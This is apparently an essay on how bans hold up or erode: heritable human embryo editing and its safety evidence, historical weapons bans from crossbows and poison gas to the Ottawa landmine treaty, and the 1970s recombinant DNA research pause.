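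He told The New York Times (2026) in January that the experiment had produced three "healthy, beautiful babies", but nobody has independently examined them. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer, observes in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* that some people take the lack of reported problems as proof that embryo editing is safe. Three children are too few to show this, because even if the procedure seriously harmed half of all children, all three would be healthy one time in eight. But the reaction shows that a harm-based argument for a ban can lose support even when the evidence of safety is poor.

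### From "never" to "not yet"

*Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) still described a broad consensus, at least in Western countries, for banning changes to the germline. But in December 2015, the committee behind the first international summit had already set conditions for clinical use, asking for safety and consensus first. It also supported laboratory research on germline cells and wanted the question revisited regularly.

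In 2017 the US National Academies went further and suggested that heritable editing might one day be allowed for certain serious diseases. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that they did not call for a moratorium or a prohibition. In July 2018 a more permissive report from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, concluded that heritable editing could be ethically acceptable if it served the welfare of the future person and did not increase disadvantage, discrimination or division in society. Neither condition limits editing to the treatment of disease, so some enhancements could in principle meet both.

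He's experiment did not reverse this trend. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium but explicitly rejected a permanent ban. Germany has one of the strictest embryo laws, but two months later the German Ethics Council concluded that the human germline is not categorically inviolable. It too wanted a moratorium.

The US National Academy of Medicine, the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society then asked an international commission to describe what a responsible first use would look like. The commission's report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), ruled out any pregnancy until scientists could make precise changes reliably and without unwanted ones. Even then, the commission would limit the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no other chance of a healthy,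 genetically related child. The edit would have to produce a version of the gene that is already common in the population. These are the terms of a licensing scheme, although the commission left each country to decide whether to have one.

Official opinion became somewhat more cautious after that. The organisers of the third summit, in 2023, called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time". In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, and two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the call in August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved ethical and governance concerns. They want the moratorium to last until legal frameworks exist and society reaches a consensus. Hunt led the alliance when it first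 called for the moratorium. The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler made a similar proposal in June (*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, 2026).

A ten-year moratorium rests on the same kind of reasons as the 2020 commission's list of conditions, though it may sound stricter. New evidence could remove the doubts about need and safety, and people's views could change enough to meet the demand for consensus. Campaigners against cloning said in 1997 that a five-year ban was no ban at all, and they could make the same complaint about this moratorium.

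The industry also has a strategic reason to support the ban. Edward Lanphier, then the alliance's chairman, and four colleagues warned in *Nature* in March 2015 that public outcry over embryo editing could hinder therapies that change only body cells. Companies that sell such therapies lose nothing under a ban on heritable editing, but a scandal would hurt them. This doesn't make their safety concerns insincere, but it helps explain why they are among the ban's firmest supporters.

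### The British exception for mitochondrial disease

Britain already allows one kind of heritable genetic change. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal diseases. To keep a child from inheriting them, British doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, remove the nuclear DNA from both, and put the parents' nuclear DNA into the donor's egg. The child gets nearly all of its genes from the parents and healthy mitochondria from the donor. A daughter will pass the donor's mitochondria on to any children she has.

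Parliament approved the procedure in 2015, and the fertility regulator decides on each case. British law still forbids starting a pregnancy with edited nuclear DNA, so the procedure is a licensed exception to a ban. The government admitted that the change was heritable but denied that it was "genetic modification", which it defined as covering only nuclear DNA. With that definition, it could make the exception and still claim to oppose genetically modified babies.

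It is less clear whether Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention would have allowed this if Britain had been a party. As *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity* explains, the purpose was to prevent a particular child from being born with a disease, but supporters also pointed out that later generations would benefit. Benefiting later generations might count as a further aim, which Article 13 forbids, or as a foreseen side effect, which it arguably allows.

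In July 2025 the Newcastle clinic that pioneered the procedure reported its first results. It had treated 22 women. Seven had given birth to eight babies, and one more pregnancy was under way. All eight babies were healthy at birth. In six, the level of faulty mitochondrial DNA was at least 95% lower than in the mother's fertilised egg, and in the other two it was 77 to 88% lower. The procedure carries over some of the mother's mitochondria with the nuclear DNA, so doctors will have to follow the children for years to learn whether the faulty ones multiply.

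Opponents predicted in 2015 that the exception would lead to designer babies. Eleven years later, Britain still does not permit nuclear editing. In its press release *Two human embryos, with and without the gene NANOG*, the University of Cambridge confirms that using edited embryos to prevent inherited disease would still be illegal there. This is some evidence that a country can make a narrow exception and keep to it. The evidence would be stronger if doctors had had a safe way to edit nuclear DNA during those years, because there would have been more pressure to permit it.

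### Do the new editors answer the safety objection?

Experiments with CRISPR gave the ban's defenders good evidence. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used it on embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half of the embryos, and some lost an entire chromosome. It is also easier to explain how such an error harms a child than how cloning does, because the edited embryo could have developed without the edit, whereas a cloned child could not have existed without being cloned.

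Base editors nick one strand of the DNA and chemically change a single letter, so the cell does not have to rejoin a complete break. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) reported Egli's first results with them. The team edited PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes for the form of haemoglobin that fetuses use. When they injected the editor as a protein, 61% of the 77 cells they examined had the intended PCSK9 change in both copies of the gene, 23% had it in one copy, and 16% had not changed.

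Unintended edits depended heavily on the guide molecule. With the PCSK9 guide, the team checked 146 suspect places elsewhere in the genome and found editing at only one, at a rate below 1%. With the haemoglobin guide, they found it at 11 of 14 places, and the worst of these was edited in about 37% of the DNA they read. All 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA stopped developing within days, while about a third of those that received it as protein reached a later stage.

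The same month, *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (Bower, Orsi and colleagues, 2026) described a British experiment that used base editing to switch off a gene and learn its function. The researchers found the intended edit in 39 of 46 samples from 12 embryos, unintended editing of at most 0.15% at the ten places they checked, and no loss of chromosome material. But in 10 of the 12 embryos, the editor also changed a neighbouring DNA letter. That change was harmless in this gene but might not be in another.

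The preprint's title described editing "without chromosomal alterations", but by the time *Nature* published the Columbia study in September, Egli's team had found large deletions, though far fewer than with CRISPR, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Egli concluded that safe clinical use was "currently not possible". His colleague Stepan Jerabek said that an editor has to damage DNA to change it. In a statement from IOCB Prague, *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), Jerabek also said that the team aimed to understand DNA repair, not to develop a method of modifying people.

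The hardest problem may be mosaicism, in which some of an embryo's cells carry the edit and others do not. In the June preprint, seven of the nine embryos suitable for testing were mosaic. If the unedited cells go on to form the liver, an edit against a liver disease may fail. A clinic cannot check every cell without destroying the embryo, as scientists explained at a South African meeting described in Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). Suppose that a tenth of the cells are unedited and a clinic tests five cells chosen at random. The chance that all five carry the edit, so that the embryo looks perfect, is

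0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. If only 1% of the cells are faulty, it is 95%. The real odds are probably worse, because clinics take their sample from the part of the embryo that becomes the placenta and not the part that becomes the child. The Columbia team thinks that editing five to twelve hours after fertilisation, before the embryo copies its DNA, would avoid mosaicism. If they are right, the problem would largely disappear without better testing.

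Companies want to solve these problems. Nucleus Genomics, which screens IVF embryos for disease risks and for genes linked to height and intelligence, will support the next stage of Egli's research. Its chief clinical officer co-authored the Columbia study, and its spokeswoman describes editing as a possible part of a "Genetic Optimization" service. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to find out whether heritable editing can be made safe. Origin Genomics, the New York startup, has a similar aim.

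American university laboratories have mostly avoided editing embryos until now, following what the biochemist Alexis Komor calls a "gentleman's agreement". Komor thinks the Columbia team may have broken it, and that the damage will be greater if other scientists accept the work. Egli replies that his results count against using the method for enhancement, since nobody could justify such risks without a medical need. Both could be right, because the experiment documented new dangers but also made embryo editing look more like ordinary research.

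### Which reasons would survive safe editing?

If the companies succeed in making an edited embryo as likely as any other to become a healthy child, they would remove the main obstacle the 2020 commission identified and Germany's original reason for its law. Their success would affect the other reasons for the ban differently.

**Medical need.** Few couples need editing, because clinics can usually test IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. If both parents carry a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected. With five embryos, the chance that all are affected is about one in a thousand (0.25⁵). For a dominant disease inherited from one parent, such as most cases of Huntington's, it is one in 32 (0.5⁵). Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley and one of Lanphier's co-authors in 2015, asks why anyone would swap a method used safely about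 15 million times since 1978 for one with obvious risks.

But testing cannot help a couple whose embryos will all inherit the disease, and treating patients by editing their body cells may make such couples more common. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that people treated this way can still pass on their mutations. If two sickle cell patients recover after taking Casgevy and have children together, all their embryos will have the disease. Their child could probably have the same treatment later, but it is gruelling and expensive. Jerabek and colleagues mention a larger group that might use embryo editing. Many couples who have their embryos tested end up without a baby, partly because so few embryos are healthy, and editing could increase the number available. The argument that editing is unnecessary therefore depends on current medicine, and it is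 weakest for the families with the most sympathetic cases.

One objection to heritable genome editing is that descendants cannot consent to it. But no child consents to its genes, and parents already consent to vaccinations and operations for children too young to decide. If an edit were safe and prevented a fatal illness, most people would probably accept the parents' consent on the same grounds, so their objection is about risk. Lack of consent would still be an objection to a safe edit only for someone who believes, as the Council of Europe's assembly did in 1982, that people have a right to unaltered genes.

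Consent causes a more practical difficulty in trials. The philosopher Bryan Cwik argues, in an article summarised in BioEdge's *NEJM debates repairing human germlines*, that researchers would need to monitor the edited children, then their children and grandchildren, because subtle effects might take two or three generations to appear. Any of them could refuse, and even if they all agreed, a regulator who insisted on seeing healthy grandchildren would have to wait about half a century. A strict enough demand for proof of safety can therefore make a temporary ban almost permanent, as in Kass's argument about the first human trial of cloning.

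One argument for the ban is that harm from a heritable edit would be permanent. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan urged the Council of Europe in 2017 not to reaffirm its ban. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026), they now argue that emerging ways of reversing an edit at the molecular level undermine the traditional prohibition. If a later generation could undo a mistake, regulators could learn from their errors, as they do with medicines.

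One reply is that reversal would come too late for the first child. If an edit disrupts brain development before birth, the harm is done by the time anyone notices, and nobody can restore the original DNA in every cell of an adult. Undoing the edit in that person's children would require another heritable edit, with its own risk of errors, unless the first edit included an off switch. The family would also have to know about the mistake and agree to have children through IVF. Reversibility would still help by limiting how far a mistake could spread. It would not answer the objection that heritable editing is wrong in itself, because that objection does not depend on whether an edit can be undone.

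**Inequality and eugenics.** D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, warns that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Safe editing would make this worry more serious because more people would want it. But public funding could remove much of the inequality, and countries accept unequal access to many other things that help children. The word "eugenics" covers two further objections. One is the fear that governments or social pressure will push parents to have approved kinds of children, which is a prediction and could turn out false. The other is that choosing children for their traits expresses contempt for disabled people. This objection is intrinsic, so no evidence would refute it.

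Both forms of the eugenics objection apply to choosing embryos as well as to editing them. Nucleus Genomics advertised its screening, which involves no editing, on the New York subway with the slogan "have your best baby". A country that bans editing because of eugenics but lets companies sell embryo selection for intelligence needs to explain why it treats the two differently. It might answer that selection can only choose among the genes the parents already have, while editing could go much further. That answer is a line-holding reason, because it depends on a claim about how far parents will go.

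UNESCO's description of the genome as humanity's heritage could support an intrinsic objection to editing, since even safe edits would alter that heritage. But the genome already changes with every child, who is born with dozens of new mutations, and a few hundred edited children would make no measurable difference to a population of eight billion. The commission's 2020 rule weakens the objection further, because doctors who only replace a rare harmful version of a gene with one that most people already have add nothing new to the gene pool. A defender could say that the heritage is symbolic and that people's refusal to redesign it is what matters. This position is consistent, but it would also seem to condemn mitochondrial donation, which gave seven families healthy babies.

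**Enhancement.** Safe editing would strengthen the fear that therapy will lead to enhancement, because a safe method would be easier to sell to healthy people. Urnov calls the Columbia work "a how-to manual" for people who want to improve babies. For now, biology limits what they could do. Hundreds or thousands of genes influence traits like height, and Egli thinks the practical limit is perhaps five genes per embryo. If five edits each worked independently in 61% of cells, only about 8% of cells would have all five (0.61⁵).

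Even with a single gene, though, it is hard to separate therapy from enhancement. The PCSK9 edit would lower cholesterol in someone who might never have had a heart attack, and He's CCR5 edit was meant to protect healthy children from a virus they might never meet. A regulator could call either edit prevention or improvement. The commission's rule that the new version must already be common would exclude the PCSK9 edit, and Jerabek and colleagues accept that neither of their edits would qualify. Supporters of a total ban need to show that regulators would abandon such a rule under pressure. Britain's experience with mitochondria suggests they might not, but Britain has a strong regulator, while the United States leaves most embryo work to private companies.

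The reasons that best survive the removal test are the intrinsic objections, which few official bodies now rely on, and the argument that a ban keeps editing from extending to enhancement, which depends on how well regulators behave.

### The law in 2026

So far the law has changed much less than expert opinion. Japan, which had relied on guidelines without criminal penalties, turned to a criminal ban in 2026, and Wits University reports that still no country has a law explicitly permitting heritable editing. The justification for a ban has weakened instead. In 1997 Europe's rule was a prohibition in principle, and by 2020 the leading scientific academies were describing how to lift such a prohibition safely.

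South Africa came closest to relaxing its rules. Its 2024 research ethics guidelines included a section on heritable editing, which many readers took as permission. The National Health Research Ethics Council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected and asked for wider consultation. The council maintains that neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act authorised heritable editing as therapy. Lawyers disagree about whether the section of the Act that clearly prohibits reproductive cloning also covers heritable editing.

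A national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 reached no decision. Participants agreed that safety would not settle the matter, and said questions would remain about unequal access, eugenic misuse and the effect on people living with genetic conditions. The law professor Donrich Thaldar, by contrast, cited a recent South African ruling on choosing a child's sex through IVF and proposed that the constitutional right to make reproductive decisions should also cover heritable editing, so that the state would have to justify any restriction. If a court accepted this, the ban's defenders would have to produce evidence for their reasons, and an appeal to the common heritage of humanity would probably not be enough.

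## Which weapons bans failed, and why?

Crossbows, bombs dropped from the air, poison gas and anti-personnel mines all stayed in use, or returned to use, after a church or a treaty banned them. The ban on gas later recovered, so it is the most useful of these cases for judging what it takes to restore a failed ban.

### The church's ban on crossbows

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a meeting of Catholic bishops in Rome, forbade the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers" against Christians, but not against non-Christians, and called it hateful to God. Pope Urban II had issued a similar ban in 1097. The council's ban covered ordinary bows as well as crossbows, as the Polish study *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie* notes. Writers often cite it as the classic futile weapons ban, and usually describe it as a ban on crossbows alone.

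The bishops did not explain their claim that God hated archery. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that the objection was to the inhumanity of killing from a distance, because ordinary bows killed from further away and had long been acceptable. They think it more likely that crossbows threatened the social order, because a commoner with little training could kill an armoured knight. But the ban also mentioned archers, who needed years of practice, which counts against this theory. The same council also restricted the days on which Christians could fight one another, so the bishops may simply have wanted Christians to kill fewer Christians.

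Few rulers acted on the church's ban on crossbows. Some reference works report that the German king Conrad III condemned the weapon in his lands, but it was widely used by the end of the twelfth century and remained the standard archery weapon in France for several hundred years. A ruler who gave up crossbows would have faced enemies who still used them, and the church could threaten offenders only with spiritual penalties.

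Henry VIII of England ran into the same difficulty with guns. In 1523 he banned anyone earning less than £100 a year from having them, but when he went to war with France in 1543 he let every male aged 16 or over have them. Japan's rulers, by contrast, let guns fall almost out of use for 250 years after 1603. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this mainly to the lack of any serious enemy at home or abroad.

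### The Hague declarations of 1899

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments adopted three declarations on new weapons. The declarations banned dropping projectiles from balloons, firing projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas, and using bullets that expand in the body. Each declaration applied only in wars between states that had accepted it.

The balloon ban was to last five years. Delegates feared that balloons would fly over the front and bomb undefended towns. The problem was that nobody could steer a balloon or aim from it properly. The bombs were no crueler than cannon shells, which wound people in much the same way. William Crozier, an American delegate, argued that a better aircraft might one day save lives by striking at the decisive point of a battle and shortening it. He did not want governments to give that up for good before they knew what aircraft could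 do. The declaration was therefore a moratorium, and better engineering could remove the reason for it.

The 1899 Hague ban on dropping explosives from balloons had expired by the time a second Hague conference renewed it in 1907. Germany and France did not sign the renewal. The conference also prohibited bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", which covered aeroplanes. Early in the First World War, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. German air raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people during the war.

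Between the wars, air power theorists such as the Italian Giulio Douhet argued that bombing cities would make the inhabitants demand peace. Even so, in September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Franklin Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that it was not an "undefended" city. Poland could barely retaliate, but Britain could, and Hitler told his air force to attack only military targets there. On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and soon each side was trying to destroy the other's cities.

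By then the rule had become a limit on which targets could be attacked, and crews who could not reliably hit a factory could not follow it. British raids on supposedly military targets in Germany were already hitting whole towns.

The ban on expanding bullets fared much better. The objection was that they cause unnecessary suffering, because they tear a far larger wound than an ordinary bullet, which is usually enough to stop a soldier. Armies therefore gave up little. Even so, many colonial powers argued that the ban applied only to wars among Europeans, as Lena Trabucco recalls in an essay for the Hoover Institution. That argument was easy to make because the declaration covered only wars between its own members. Police forces still use expanding bullets, so governments evidently accept the wound in some settings.

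An army lost very little by renouncing expanding bullets, but without bombing it would have had no way to reach an enemy's factories. In 1914 nobody yet knew how much an army would lose by renouncing gas.

### Poison gas from Ypres to the 1925 Protocol

France used tear gas grenades within weeks of war breaking out in 1914, but they had no effect because the gas drifted away in the open air. Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops that October and 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians in January 1915, also without effect. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine into the French lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops.

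When France and Britain protested, Germany answered that the Hague declaration covered only gas delivered by projectile. This defense was valid for the attack at Ypres, but not for the gas shells Germany had already fired. Britain released chlorine from canisters at Loos a few months later, and some of it blew back over British troops. Soon both sides were firing gas shells and no longer claimed to observe the declaration.

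Germany turned to gas in the First World War because it hoped to break the stalemate and feared that France would use gas first. Gas didn't break the stalemate. The armies fired 66 million gas shells, but most troops with masks survived them, and gas caused only about 0.5% of the war's 17 million deaths.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol closed the loophole Germany had used by banning gas attacks by any means of delivery, but it let states keep stocks of gas, as it did with biological weapons. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas in the Second World War, yet none of them used gas on any scale in battle. All expected retaliation, and by then they knew that gas gave little advantage against troops with masks.

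Neither restraint protected people who had no masks or gas of their own. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, Japan used gas against China, Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. Britain similarly planned, in case of a German invasion, to use explosives against troops landing on the beaches and gas against captured ports, where dockworkers would have no protection.

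### Rebuilding the chemical ban with inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids states to make, possess or use chemical weapons. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which also inspects chemical plants. Trager (2022) argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the treaty on biological weapons has no such inspectors because governments thought those weapons were less effective on the battlefield.

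Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 2022 members had destroyed 99% of their declared stocks, and the United States finished destroying its own in 2023. The Convention made several governments destroy weapons they had spent heavily to build, and outsiders could check that they had done so.

Syria is the Chemical Weapons Convention's worst failure. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Inspectors then oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that Bashar al-Assad's forces had kept using sarin and chlorine, including in an attack on Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. The investigators established much of what had happened, but this did not stop the attacks. Chlorine has so many peaceful uses that inspectors could not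 have removed it all. The victims could not retaliate in kind, and Russia protected Assad in the Security Council.

In Ukraine, the accusations mostly concern milder agents. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and of using tear gas as a method of warfare. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine in turn. OPCW experts later confirmed that samples from the Ukrainian front contained CS, a common tear gas, but identifying who had used it was not their task.

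The Convention allows police to use tear gas on a crowd but bars soldiers from using it on an enemy. Scharre and Lamberth call this perverse, but the battlefield ban can help prevent escalation, because troops who see a cloud coming cannot tell which gas it is and may respond with something worse. The First World War offers some evidence for this, since the armies went from tear gas to chlorine in about eight months. If the accusations against Russia are true, its use of tear gas is a more serious breach than the effects on any one soldier would suggest.

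Assad's government and Russia denied using chemical weapons, much as the Soviet Union denied having biological ones. The governments that have returned to anti-personnel mines have instead argued openly that they need the weapons.

### The case against anti-personnel mines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches a wire, so it can kill a farmer decades after the war has ended. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), a study written mainly by a retired British brigadier, Patrick Blagden, put the number of landmine victims at about 2,000 a month. It cited a UN estimate that mines were at least ten times more likely to hurt a civilian after a conflict than a combatant during one. A mine that cost $3 to buy cost between $200 and $1,000 to clear. UN teams removed about 85,000 mines in 1994, while armies and militias laid at least two million.

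Military experts told the Red Cross in January 1994 that professional armies used mines responsibly and that irregular forces were to blame for the casualties. Blagden tested this claim against 26 conflicts since 1940 and found few in which anyone had used mines as military doctrine and the law required. Soldiers under fire rarely map and mark minefields properly. This supports a ban, because a rule that permits only careful use won't hold if armies are seldom careful.

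The study also found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Infantry had advanced through minefields and accepted the losses, and armies had suffered casualties from their own mines. The officers who reviewed the findings concluded that the mines' humanitarian consequences far outweighed their "limited military utility". Fifty-five serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed this conclusion by August 1997.

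Governments had negotiated over mines under the treaty that also produced the blinding laser ban, but those talks required consensus and yielded only modest limits. Canada therefore invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside that system. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty, promising "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

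According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 have cleared every known minefield. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The treaty required more change than most weapons bans, at least from countries that had relied on mines.

### Why Russia's neighbours left

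In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty. They wrote in a statement published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced in April that it also intended to withdraw. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December 2025, Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The treaty still had 162 members in December 2026.

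Finland's government gave the most detailed military reasons. Its armed forces had advised that mines would slow an attacker and reduce Finnish casualties, and that conscripts could easily learn to use them, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns*. President Alexander Stubb admitted that Finland faced no immediate military threat. His *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* instead cites the country's long border with Russia, which is not a party to the treaty, and the way Russia now fights.

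The mine ban treaty's exit clause gives governments a reason to leave before they face an immediate threat. A withdrawal takes six months and cannot take effect while the departing state is at war, so a government that thinks it might need mines one day has to leave while it is still at peace. The clause was meant to hold members to the ban in wartime, and it probably does so but also leads nervous members to leave earlier.

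Ukraine belongs to the treaty and did not leave in time. In July 2025 it told the other members that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, arguing that Russia's heavy use of mines had given the aggressor a one-sided advantage. The United States had already begun supplying Ukraine with anti-personnel mines in late 2024. In December 2025 the other members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They have a strong legal case, since a ban meant for wartime would achieve little if war suspended it. But they were asking a country under invasion to do without a weapon that its enemy was using against it.

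American policy moved the same way on 2 December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dropped the Biden administration's restrictions on where US forces could use mines. Zaghloul (2026) reports in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* that Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028. At the clearance costs of the 1990s, removing that many would cost between $200 million and $1 billion.

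### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and then act much like mines, so the humanitarian argument for a ban is nearly the same as for mines. A 2008 treaty bans cluster munitions, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined it. Russia and Ukraine have both used them in their current war, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023.

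Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so, and also cited the threat from Russia. The other four states that left the mine treaty had never joined the one on cluster munitions, so they had never given up those weapons. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, mistakenly told parliament that Poland might withdraw from the cluster munitions treaty, an error corrected in *Poland and Baltic states plan to withdraw from anti-landmine convention* (Notes from Poland, 2025).

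### Was the humanitarian reason refuted or outweighed?

None of the departing governments has claimed that mines are less dangerous to civilians than people thought in 1997, and the casualty figures would not support that claim. Mines and other explosives left by war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. About 84% were civilians, and half of those were children, according to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In Syria casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, largely because people were going home after the war, which is the delayed harm the treaty's supporters had described. Finland says it "remains committed to the humanitarian objectives" of the treaty it has left.

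The departing states promise to use mines lawfully, implying that they can avoid most of the harm. But Blagden found that armies had followed the rules only in special conditions, including a short war, a fairly static front, and enough money to clear the mines promptly afterwards. Finland has a disciplined army and could probably pay for the clearance, but a Russian attack might lead to a war lasting years, as it has in Ukraine.

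The estimate of military value has changed most. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary") attributes Finland's reversal to several causes, among them political shifts in Finland and the United States, but above all to a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics drawn from the war in Ukraine.

That assessment may be wrong. SaferGlobe (2025), a Finnish peace and security organisation, argues that Finland had already replaced its mines with other obstacles, so the gain from bringing them back may be marginal. Dense Russian minefields slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, but they also contained anti-tank mines, which the treaty permits, so it is hard to tell how much the anti-personnel mines contributed. Blagden complained in 1996 that hardly anyone had studied what anti-personnel mines add to anti-tank mines.

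So the humanitarian reason was outweighed without being refuted. This was possible because, although the treaty's wording was absolute, much of the case for it weighed great harm to people against a small military benefit. Someone who thought it wrong to leave behind a weapon that a soldier or a child could set off would have no reason to change their mind when the benefit rose. In 2004 ten officers who reviewed the Red Cross study, including one from Ukraine, said that using the mines was "not justifiable under any circumstances". But they also thought the mines offered no military advantage, so we can't tell whether they would have held that view if they had seen one.

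### Lost reasons and useful weapons

Very few weapons bans have failed because the reason for them stopped applying. The best example is the weight limit in the 1868 ban on exploding bullets, which covers every explosive projectile under 400 grams. Armies now routinely fire explosive rounds lighter than that at vehicles and equipment. The ban was meant to prevent needless wounds, and these rounds are not designed to explode inside a person, so Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states still respect the ban's purpose even though they ignore its exact terms.

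The balloon declaration also rested on doubts about a new machine that engineers might resolve, but armies began bombing cities long before they could aim well. The danger to civilians was much larger in 1940 than in 1899. Governments accepted it because they expected bombing to help them win, and later because they wanted to retaliate.

Rulers also thought crossbows, gas in 1915 and mines in 2025 too useful to give up. In Syria, Assad could use gas with little fear of retaliation, so even a modest advantage was enough reason to use it. Only the crossbow had clearly proved useful by the time rulers ignored the ban on it. Gas did not break the stalemate in the First World War, and bombing did not make the people of London or Berlin demand peace. Finland is also acting on the expectation that mines will be useful, since its first new ones are still two years away.

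## What happens to a research ban when the science changes?

Weapons bans have mostly failed because governments wanted the weapons. Research bans face another kind of pressure, because scientists may learn more about the danger or gain abilities they lacked when the ban began. A ban can also block the experiments that would show whether it is needed. These pressures have already affected limits on joining DNA from different species and on growing human embryos in the laboratory. They will probably affect a recent call not to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

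### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often so that bacteria will copy it. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

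In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

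About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Nearly all agreed that every experiment needed adequate containment. This could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) matches the strength of containment to the estimated risk and postpones only the most dangerous experiments. The pause had lasted about seven months. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines still prohibited a few things outright, including releasing engineered organisms into the environment.

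The feared harms did not appear. In 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less likely to infect mice than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and soon most experiments needed no special approval. In 1983 it approved an outdoor test of bacteria engineered to protect crops from frost, although a lawsuit delayed the test until 1987.

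A clean safety record alone would not have justified all this. Suppose that scientists carry out 10,000 experiments without an accident. They can then be 95% confident that the chance of an accident, p, is below about 0.03% per experiment, because

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0003

That is reassuring if an accident would make one technician ill, but much less reassuring if it could start an epidemic. The studies of how the bacteria behaved mattered more, because they gave reason to think an epidemic would not happen.

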